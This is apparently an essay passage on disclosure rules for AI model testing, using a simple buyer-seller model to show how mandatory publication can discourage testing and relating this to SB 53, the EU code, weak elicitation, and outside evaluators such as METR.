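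A developer can't publish a result it doesn't have. In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a rule forcing sellers to publish test results may lead them not to test. In 2012 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell similarly argued that companies have more reason to investigate product risks if they can keep bad results to themselves.

Suppose a product's quality is either 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the seller can pay for a test that reveals which. The law requires sellers to publish any result. Buyers therefore believe a seller that says it has not tested, and pay the average, 50. A seller that tests gets 100 half the time and 0 half the time, which also averages 50, so after paying for the test it expects to earn less than a seller that doesn't test, however cheap the test is.

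If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller may have tested and hidden a result of 0, so buyers assume the worst and pay nothing. A seller that doesn't test therefore gets 0. A seller that tests still gets 50 on average before costs, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 50. In equilibrium, every seller then tests, those with a result of 100 disclose it, and buyers correctly assume that the rest have a 0.

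Less skeptical buyers weaken the incentive but don't remove it. If they pay s for silence, a seller that tests gets 100 half the time and s the other half. Testing pays if

(100 + s)/2 − cost > s, or cost < 50 − s/2

If buyers are completely naive and pay 50 when a seller discloses nothing, testing is still worthwhile for a seller if it costs less than 25. But sellers with a bad result stay silent and collect 50 for a worthless product. The voluntary rule produces more tests but also lets companies mislead naive readers about the results.

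Precision rules could discourage testing in the same way, as Deversi and colleagues suspected. The danger is greatest for expensive tests that are likely to produce unfavorable results, such as long trials with skilled attackers.

The usual reply is to require the tests as well. If every seller must test at a cost of 10 and publish the result, none can profit by avoiding the test. Whether the test is worth 10 depends on how people use the result. If buyers would have bought the product either way, the test only moves money from bad sellers to good ones. If a bad result stops the release of a model that would have caused damage of 100, the test prevents an average loss of 50.

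SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result from a test can leave that test out of the framework. The EU code goes further by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations for listed dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A compulsory test can still be weak. If Heron's developer had to test for help with toxic gas, it could type 400 simple requests and never hire the chemists. The requirement would have to cover elicitation, and somebody would have to judge whether the developer had really tried. Letting an outsider run tests avoids part of this problem, because the tests then depend less on the developer's willingness to look. OpenAI has agreed to let METR do this within one training run.
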